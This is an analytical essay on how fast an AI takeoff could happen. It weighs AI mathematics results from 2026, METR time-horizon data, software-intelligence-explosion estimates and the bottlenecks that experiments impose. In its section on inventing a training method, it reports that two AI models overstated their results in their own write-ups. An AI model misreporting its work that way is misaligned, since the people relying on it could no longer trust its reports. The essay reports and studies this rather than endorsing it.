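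Zahavy's conclusion that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump is stronger than his evidence, since he examines one discovery and runs no experiment. He also accepts that a model could notice the conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at any distance, and theories in which effects take time to travel. So a learner has signs of trouble other than prediction errors. Models can also manage a modest form of abduction. Zahavy says the ARC puzzle test requires abduction, because the solver has to guess a hidden rule from two to five examples, and OpenAI's o3 solved about 76% of the puzzles in the test's first version in December 2024. His claim could still hold for inventing the revealing situation in the first place, but nobody has yet tested a large model on that under fair conditions.

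### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics avoids the problem of leaks because researchers can ask for something that nobody has found yet. Until 2026, AI systems had solved few open problems that most mathematicians had heard of. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier about points on a flat surface. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Zhang reports that Mullainathan called the disproof a real conceptual advance because the model introduced some small new abstractions and didn't just try every possibility. Mullainathan added that it mostly combined ideas already in the literature.

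OpenAI then tried the same thing in bulk. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore made progress on roughly one problem in eleven. That would be a remarkable record for a person, and the failed attempts used only computing time.

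On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation of it in about 17 million lines of Lean code. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero. The locations of these zeros control how far the prime numbers can stray from their average spacing. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Volunteers had confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement that number theorists had agreed on beforehand, and several independently written programs had checked the steps.

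Almost nobody had expected the proof so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might arrive in 2050. Experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that another of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems would be solved by the end of the year.

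*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reports that Alpöge guided Claude's work over months, whereas OpenAI used single prompts. He started in a simpler area of mathematics, then moved the search to another where he hoped to combine two ideas, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). He credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late on, and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes his summary that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

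Claude had already changed direction without a person's help in August, when it obtained a partial result on the share of the zeta function's zeros that lie where Riemann conjectured they all do. Its first 650 or so ideas all failed. In a second round, it divided the work among some 60 agents. Another copy of Claude had instructed one agent to develop a particular idea. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) records that this agent found the idea didn't work, then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions hadn't suggested. The session lasted three hours and 34 minutes. Anthropic presents the result as an extension of mathematicians' existing ideas.

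None of this strictly refutes Zahavy, because every proof follows from axioms that people chose long ago, and people posed each problem. He also limits his proposal to the physical sciences. But calling the search for a long proof "deduction" is misleading, because at each step a mathematician could write down countless true statements, nearly all of them useless. Choosing which to prove, and which new objects to define, takes much of the judgement that people call creative. The results of 2026 show that machines can exercise that judgement when somebody supplies a goal and a proof checker can confirm success.

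### How many new layers?

A layer supports later knowledge, so a theorem isn't automatically a new layer. While working on Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1840s, Ernst Kummer invented "ideal numbers". He didn't prove the theorem, but a large part of modern algebra grew out of ideal numbers.

The Riemann hypothesis seemed to call for something comparable. Williams notes that in March, Tao said a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new link between unconnected areas. So far the proof looks more like a new link. In his blog post *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three AI-assisted results announced that day by how well people have digested them, and puts this proof last. Torres reports his first impression that it draws on much of the Langlands program, a large network of conjectures and theorems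 linking number theory to other fields. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks it uses most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Few people could hold all of that in mind, so this may be a case where a machine benefited from escaping the burden of knowledge.

It also means that people had probably overestimated how many layers were still undiscovered. Many mathematicians thought a proof would need mathematics that didn't exist yet, when most of what it needed may already have been published. The same could be true of other famous problems, or of none, and there may be no way to tell before someone solves them.

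It is too early to say what new concepts the proof contains. Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in computer-checked mathematics, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Five days after the first version appeared, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist, has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of several AI systems. Its second draft runs to 265 pages and still leaves thirteen steps unproved in ordinary mathematical language (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

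Mathematicians can use the theorem straight away for some purposes. In 1976, Gary Miller found a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and proved that it never makes a mistake if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. His test is now certain to work, and nobody had to read the 17 million lines to know that. Computer scientists had already found another fast and certain test in 2002, so this gain is small. But mathematicians have written hundreds of papers and books on what follows from Riemann's conjecture, and those consequences are now established.

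People can use a theorem without learning new techniques from its proof. Two months earlier, Tao (2026) had warned that an AI solution could spoil a good problem, such as whether the standard equations for a moving fluid can break down. The answer matters little to weather forecasters, who already know how well their computer models work, but mathematicians wanted the ideas that a solution would force them to develop. OpenAI solved the problem later that month. Torres reports that three researchers have since argued that the company's written proof doesn't match the one verified in Lean. Someone who studies the written proof may therefore not learn how the verified one works.

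Machines may not need such explanations as much as people do. Another copy of Claude can search a Lean library and apply any result in it, whether or not a person has understood it. But mathematicians also learn from a proof which methods might be worth trying elsewhere, and a machine probably needs something similar to choose its next step. The quick rewriting of the Riemann proof suggests that AI can help draw such lessons from a proof. A fair count so far is hundreds of new results, a few small new abstractions, and no new layer that anyone has built much on. Most of the results are less than three months old, though, and Kummer's ideas took decades to become a field.

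In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to remember the proof as the moment AI overtook humans in perhaps their hardest mental work. But Williams thinks this kind of ability may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming.

### Inventing a training method

AI research is a useful place to look for the difference. Its experiments run entirely on computers, as mathematics can, but a new idea has to be tested rather than proved. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models hadn't seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated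 their results in their write-ups.

Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though their training data already mentioned the human method. Epoch AI ran into the same difficulty that affects historical models. A published discovery can test models only until developers train new ones on text that mentions it.

The task was harder than it may appear, since Epoch AI chose a method that had worked. Many human researchers try to improve training each year and most of their ideas help little, so a typical researcher given the same task and budget might also have scored 15% or less. This is only one task, but the contrast with mathematics is striking, and the overstated write-ups suggest one reason. Lean rejects a faulty proof at once, however confident its author sounds, but a researcher who tries twenty training methods will probably find one that looks good by luck, and must be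 sceptical enough to retest it.

### What thinking alone can't settle

Some writers think that the need for experiments will hold machines back almost everywhere outside mathematics. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argues that thought alone will not reveal how cells age, because somebody has to study the cells. Steven Pinker similarly argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people gain knowledge by testing explanations against the world, one subject at a time, and that a faster computer doesn't make real-world processes run faster.

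Kelly and Pinker are right that discovery needs observation at some point. But Zahavy's example is awkward for them, because Einstein reached general relativity with almost no new data. The theory then explained measurements of Mercury's orbit that astronomers had analysed more than half a century before. Kelly's argument and Zahavy's are partly in conflict. Machines will have to wait for new observations if those are the main source of great discoveries, but not if the main source is jumps of imagination, which machines may be unable to make.

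How long researchers must wait for a test result varies enormously between fields. Rubinstein's most thorough check of the shortened Riemann proof took a computer about five hours, and a mathematician needs no other evidence that the theorem is true. In biology the quickest tests also take hours, because common gut bacteria can double every 20 minutes. Human cells in a dish take about a day to divide. A laboratory mouse lives for two or three years, so testing whether a drug extends its life takes at least that long, and the same test in people would take decades.

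Simulation can replace some of these experiments. But Stephen Wolfram, the creator of Mathematica, explains in *Can AI Solve Science?* that knowing a system's rules isn't always enough to predict it quickly. For some systems there is no shortcut, and a computer has to apply the rules step by step to find out what happens. He calls this computational irreducibility. Simulating a protein's motion shows how long step-by-step calculation can take. A standard simulation moves the atoms forward by about 2.5 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) at a time, so one second of motion takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ steps, each of which depends on the one before. The fastest specialised machines run roughly a million steps per second for a small protein, so the simulation would take about 13 years.

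A shortcut can exist for the question that scientists care about. Biologists mostly wanted to know a protein's final shape, and DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts it without simulating the folding. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. But AlphaFold had to learn from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century, often spending months or years on each.

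Running experiments in parallel also saves time, up to a point. Suppose one of about 20,000 human genes makes a cancer cell resistant to a drug. A laboratory that tested half of the remaining candidates together in each round would need up to 15 rounds. With modern gene editing, biologists can find the gene in one round. They disable a different gene in each cell, add the drug to a flask of millions of cells, and see which survive.

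This stops working when several genes act together. There are about 200 million pairs of genes and 1.3 trillion groups of three. Testing every group of three on 500 cells each, at a million cells per millilitre, would take about 670,000 litres of liquid, roughly a quarter of an Olympic swimming pool. Biologists need a theory to predict which groups are worth testing, and a machine that thinks better could save a great deal of time here. Such a machine would have the same advantage over brute force as a network that finds its variables one at a time.

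Machines can also do more with old data. Nobody has read all the medical literature, and Swanson found his link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome without doing an experiment. Old records can shorten some of the longest waits. Researchers in Framingham, Massachusetts, began following more than 5,000 residents in 1948 and recorded who later developed heart disease. Doctors learned from such studies that high blood pressure is an early warning of heart disease, so they can now judge a drug partly by whether it lowers blood pressure within weeks. A machine might find similar warnings of ageing or cancer in existing records. Somebody would still have to check that a drug that improves the warning sign also prevents the disease, because some drugs have improved the sign without helping patients. The first such check can take as long as the disease takes to develop.

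## What do the answers imply for fast takeoff?

A takeoff lasts at least as long as its longest chain of layers that must come one after another. For each layer in the chain, a learner may have to study what is already known, think of something new, and run experiments to find out whether it is right. Suppose these steps would take people the times *s*, *t* and *e*, and that a machine does them *a*, *b* and *c* times faster. The takeoff then lasts

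*T* = (*s*₁/*a* + *t*₁/*b* + *e*₁/*c*) + (*s*₂/*a* + *t*₂/*b* + *e*₂/*c*) + …

with one bracket for each layer. Layers that don't depend on one another can proceed side by side, so only the longest chain counts.

### A hundred times faster, 2.5 times sooner

Suppose a new layer takes people ten years once they have finished studying, with six years of thinking and four of experiments. (All the figures here are invented.) A machine that thinks a hundred times faster would finish the thinking in about three weeks. If the experiments take as long as before, it would still need slightly over four years in total, making it only about 2.5 times faster than people. But if experiments take up just 5% of the ten years, the same machine would finish in about seven months, or 17 times faster.

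| Experiments' share of the time | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.2 times faster overall | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

When experiments take 40% of the time, going from a hundred times human speed to instant thought saves only three more weeks. Halving the number of experiments by choosing them better saves two years. A machine that thinks better than people could therefore gain much more than one that only thinks faster.

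One slow layer can also delay the whole chain. Suppose a chain has five layers that each take people ten years, and experiments take up 5% of that time in four layers and 40% in the fifth. People need 50 years to finish the chain. The fast-thinking machine needs about six and a half, and spends four of those years on the fifth layer.

### The layers that AI research needs

A machine needs only some layers of human knowledge to improve AI. It needs mathematics, statistics, programming and whatever researchers have learned about training networks, but very little chemistry, law or medicine. Most of what it needs is in print or in developers' own files, and a copy of a trained model has it from the start. Study therefore takes up little of the total time, except when a successor has to train again from random weights.

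AI experiments run on computers. Researchers can try an idea on a small network in minutes or hours, though they may need weeks or months to confirm that it works in a large one. Progress in AI can also shorten later experiments, whereas a discovery about mice doesn't shorten a two-year mouse study. If researchers find a way to train the same network with half the computation, they can repeat an old experiment in half the time.

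The supply of chips still limits how many experiments can run. Suppose a company's researchers have 100 ideas a month and just enough chips to test them all. If AI researchers then produce 10,000 ideas a month, the company can still test only 100, so it gains only if it can tell which ones are most promising. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, applies similar reasoning to programming. If programming is half of a researcher's work and the other half still takes as long as before, even instant programming can at most double the researcher's output.

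### Does ability come from content or from a way of learning?

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated fast takeoff on a blog in 2008, and much of their disagreement was about knowledge. Hanson holds that a mind's ability rests mostly on a lot of accumulated content, such as facts, methods and specialised tools, and that no single idea contributes very much. He admired Lenat's Cyc project for this reason. If he is right, a small team with a clever new design can't race ahead, because it would still lack the content the rest of the world has built up over a long time.

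Yudkowsky holds that a better learning algorithm can acquire content quickly, and he cites human evolution as evidence. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor some six or seven million years ago, and human brains are only about three or four times as large as chimpanzees', yet only humans have developed science. He concludes that modest changes to how a brain learns can greatly increase how much it comes to know. In 2017 he took AlphaGo Zero as further evidence because it mastered Go quickly with a fairly simple design. Hanson replied that Go is one narrow task with fixed rules, and that general ability might need a great many such systems.

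Language models partly support each of them. Networks with fairly simple designs learned a great deal of content without anyone entering it by hand, which fits Yudkowsky's view. But they learned it from an enormous amount of human-written text, and they still need far more examples than a person does. Yudkowsky also thought that one company might leave the others far behind, which hasn't happened.

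Hanson's view is also a weaker argument against fast takeoff than it first appears. Even if content took decades to accumulate, a company that has it in a set of weights can copy it in an afternoon. Only content that the next system needs and nobody has yet could slow a takeoff.

One defence of fast takeoff separates a mind's present ability from its potential to learn. A Stone Age baby raised in a modern family could probably grow up to be an engineer, though an adult from the same tribe could not do an engineer's work. Small differences in potential can compound. If one learner's productivity grows by 1% a month and another's by 2%, after ten years the first is about three times as productive as at the start and the second about eleven times. A machine might also cross a threshold in its ability to tell valuable material from rubbish, and then learn far more from the same internet. Its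 developers could miss this if their tests measured only what it could already do.

Developers have already trained a language model on most of the available material by the time they test it, which weakens this argument. A sudden gain would have to come from learning much more from the same material, or from learning on the job, which models still do poorly.

### How large could a software intelligence explosion be?

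Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, try to put numbers on the acceleration. They imagine an AI company that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They hold the company's computing power constant and simulate only improvements in software. Three quantities determine the result:

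- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves once the AI researchers start work. Their estimates run from 2 to 32 times the pace of 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8.
- The return to research, *r*, depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find and how much is lost when many researchers work at once. Progress speeds up over time only if *r* is above 1. They estimate 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
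- The distance to the limit is how much more efficient AI software can become. They guess between a million and ten million billion times.

The last range starts from a comparison with people. If the first such AI took 10²⁸ operations to train, training would have to become about 10,000 times more efficient to match human learning. The paper also predicts that machines could eventually do better than people.

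They find about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen within one year. The other results are lower:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

The four-month column is the one that bears on fast takeoff. Davidson and Houlden estimate very roughly that an AI researcher far better than any human would be six years of progress ahead of their starting point. If their model is right, the chance of making that much progress in four months is between 10% and 40%. That is substantial, but it applies only after AI has fully automated AI research, and it assumes that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe. They also leave out growth in computing power, which would speed up progress. They expect a slower transition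 than the days or weeks that Bostrom thought plausible.

The initial speed-up matters more than the word "explosion" implies. In their model, the time for each doubling of software efficiency equals the time for the previous one multiplied by

2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

where *p* is lower when extra researchers add less. Take *p* = 0.3 as an illustration. At the median *r* of 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last, so after ten doublings software improves only about 1.4 times as fast as at the start. But they assume that software accounts for half of recent AI progress, so an eightfold speed-up that merely held steady would produce four years of overall progress in one year. Acceleration is much more important for the four-month results.

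Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that such an explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in software, which is about one year of progress at recent rates. Forethought, which also published Davidson and Houlden's estimates, raises a particularly serious version of this doubt. Some improvements work well only in models trained with more computing power and data. The transformer may be an example, since its advantage over older designs grew with size. Forethought suggests that if developers couldn't increase their computing power, software might improve only half as fast, which would halve the estimate of *r*.

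Halving *r* would lower its median from 1.2 to 0.6, and with *p* = 0.3 each doubling would then take about 15% longer than the last. Davidson and Houlden treat equal ratios within their range as equally likely, so the chance that *r* is above 1 is currently about 58%. Halving *r* would reduce that to about 27%, the chance that the original figure is above 2. Progress could still be fast for a while because of the initial speed-up, but it would probably be slowing down.

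### Does a machine need data on every job?

An AI that is superhuman at AI research would not necessarily be able to run a factory or draft a contract. Today's methods might need millions of worked examples of each job, and collecting those would take years. Forethought considers this objection at length and concludes that a lack of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

Forethought's argument depends on the difference between a trained network and a learning algorithm. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero can train a network to master either game. The transformer was designed for text and also works for images and sound. So an AI working entirely inside a data center could invent an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a person does, and that algorithm would probably work in factories and law offices too. An AI using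 it would still have to learn each job, but Forethought thinks developers could gather the necessary data within a few months.

This is a modern version of Yudkowsky's position, and it has the same gap. The AI that has to invent the efficient algorithm is itself an inefficient learner. Forethought discusses two ways this could slow it down.

Developers can now improve training data by paying experts to write model answers or by copying difficult tasks from real software. Once AI is better than the experts, it must create better examples than any person can. It can do this by thinking longer about each answer or by setting itself hard problems whose solutions it can check, but both methods use scarce computing power.

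The other problem, which Forethought calls the paradigm tax, closely resembles the argument from layers. Today's models understand the transformer because they have read a huge number of articles, tutorials and programs about it. A technique that an AI had just invented would have none of these. The AI could write up its discovery, but one paper wouldn't be enough for a learner that needs many examples. In Zitong Yang's experiment, even hundreds of pages of notes for each page of text taught a model only part of the material. An AI might therefore be worse than people at using techniques it had invented, even if it matched them at using those it had inherited.

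Forethought replies that this makes every step longer by roughly the same proportion, so steps that were getting shorter will keep getting shorter. Suppose successive steps would have taken 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, for a total of two years. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9, 4.5 months and so on, for a total of three years. The delay would also end once AI learned efficiently enough to master a technique from a single description.

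But the delay may not be the same at every step. A second invented technique may rest on the first, and a third on both, so each could be further than the last from anything people have written about. If the delay doubled at each step, the 12, 6 and 3 months would become 12, 12 and 12, and progress would not accelerate. Nobody has measured how the delay changes from one invented layer to the next, because no AI system has built several layers on top of each other.

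Another, simpler objection to the claim about gathering data in months is that some data may take longer to produce. An efficient learner could pick up bookkeeping very quickly, but in fields such as medicine it would still have to wait for the results of new treatments.

### Longer tasks, measured in human hours

METR tests AI systems on tasks and records how long skilled people took to do the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's largely software-based tasks, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in another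 22 months.

These hours don't include the years of education that came before the task. A programmer who finishes a task in 27 hours may have studied and practised for twenty years first. A model that completes the same task has therefore acquired those layers of knowledge, or others that suffice. But a programmer can usually do a three-day task with what they already know, while a year-long project often involves learning something new. If models remain weak at learning on the job, the trend may slow as tasks get longer.

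Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty for a machine. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier for the systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, each doubling of human time added a fairly constant amount of difficulty, which makes the recent part of the trend easier to trust than the early part.

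The doubling time looks fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at METR's rate, an error that large would shift the date when AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

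A much larger gap separates METR's tests from ordinary research. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the research tasks staff give them that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at an 80% success rate. It finds that estimates based on METR's tests are 33 times as long as those for real work inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. If both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, real work would trail the tests by about a year and a half. That lag would delay a takeoff but not slow it. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts imply, so the lag may be growing.

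Poor judgement is one likely reason for the gap. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A machine that has learned everything published about AI may still be poor at deciding what to investigate next, which it must do to build new layers of knowledge.

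### Ten times the labour, twice the progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A small team reached this estimate after spending 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

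The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks as well, so outsiders can't check the part that matters most for takeoff.

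Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that researchers must have sped up far more than twofold. Cotra reasons that because AI progress also comes from buying more chips, software must be improving two or three times as fast as before. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing available for experiments doesn't grow any faster, labour must have increased by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Researchers make the easiest improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the old amount. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve times.

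In the layer model, by contrast, if ten times as much labour speeds up software research only two or three times, waiting for experiments must make up between 26% and 44% of the original time. That waiting time limits how much any further labour can speed up the research.

| Increase in labour | Speed of software research, if labour can partly replace experiments | Speed of software research, if every experiment must still run |
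|---|---|---|
| 10 times | about 3 times | 2 to 3 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 2.2 to 3.8 times |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 2.3 to 3.9 times |

The middle column uses Cotra's square-root rule, and Davidson and Houlden's model makes the same kind of assumption. The right-hand column adds up the times, as in the ten-year example. Both fit the evidence so far, but only the square-root rule allows a software intelligence explosion. The truth probably lies between them. A good researcher can spot a mistake before an experiment runs, or design a small test that makes a large one unnecessary, but some ideas fail only at full scale. Data on what happens when AI labour grows another tenfold would help settle the dispute more than further arguments about how long machines take to study.

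OpenAI is cautious about its own figures for this reason. In September 2026 it reported that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warns that research has many possible bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't grow as fast as the amount of code its staff write or the number of experiments they run. People still choose the company's research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

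### Faster machines in slower organisations

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how fast it transforms society. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They see this as a reason to look for better ways of testing drugs, such as computer simulation, and to reform the institutions that approve drugs.

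They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. This is evidence against an imminent explosion, but it comes from only a few papers, and the agents may improve.

The point about institutions applies much more to the effects of AI than to AI itself. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, train its staff and persuade its patients before it changes how it works. An AI company can give a new model to its own researchers on the day it finishes training. Machines could therefore become far more capable in a few months while most of the economy went on much as before. This would be a fast takeoff in ability, and regulators would have little time to respond to it even if they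 had years to deal with the changes to society.

AI companies need chips, electricity and money from the rest of the economy, and building a chip factory takes years. If Davidson and Houlden are right, a company could make several years' worth of progress with the chips it already has. But if software improvements depend on ever larger training runs, AI will progress only as fast as new construction allows.

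### Hours, months or years

The length of a takeoff determines which premises of the argument from layers can be true. Suppose that getting far beyond human level requires five (another invented figure) new layers in sequence. A ten-hour takeoff leaves two hours for each layer, a four-month takeoff about 24 days, and a four-year takeoff nearly ten months.

| Length of takeoff | Prerequisites come first | Each layer takes substantial time | Each new machine must pay again |
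|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Can hold | Must fail, even for experiments | Must fail completely |
| Months | Can hold | Must fail for AI research, but can hold in other fields | Must mostly fail |
| Years | Can hold | Can hold if a layer takes months | Can hold if retraining takes months |

The claim that prerequisites come first is consistent with every row, because it concerns only the order of learning. To rule out a fast takeoff, one must also show that the layers take a long time to learn or that new machines must relearn them.

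A takeoff in hours is the hardest to reconcile with how AI systems now work. Two hours is enough time for a lot of fast thinking and many small experiments, but not for training a leading model. The machine would have to improve mostly through changes that need no retraining, or by moving its existing weights into a better design, and its ideas would have to work at full scale without lengthy tests. Alternatively, there may be few layers left to learn, or only one if a single insight about learning separates human-level AI from superintelligence, as Yudkowsky's view allows. Neither the layered structure of physics nor the history of language models rules this out, though language models have improved through many separate changes to their designs, data and training.

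A takeoff in months would allow 24 days per layer, which is enough time for many rounds of medium-sized experiments and for a successor to learn from an older model's output. New layers of AI research couldn't take much longer than that, but layers of biology or economics could, because a machine wouldn't need to master those subjects before improving itself. Successors would have to inherit most of what they need or relearn it within weeks. The takeoff would also need *r* to stay high enough, or the initial speed-up to be large enough, to produce several years of progress before software reaches its limits. At recent rates, scaling up AI labour would have to keep accelerating progress well beyond the twofold speed-up that METR estimated.

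A takeoff over years could happen even with much slower layers and much more retraining. Five generations of models that each took six months to train would need two and a half years, even if each started from random weights. Experiments could take several months per layer, and the gain from AI labour could be capped at about two to four times. Such a takeoff would be ruled out only if each new layer took several years, perhaps because important experiments can't go any faster, or if each new machine had to spend decades relearning the old layers, as a child does.
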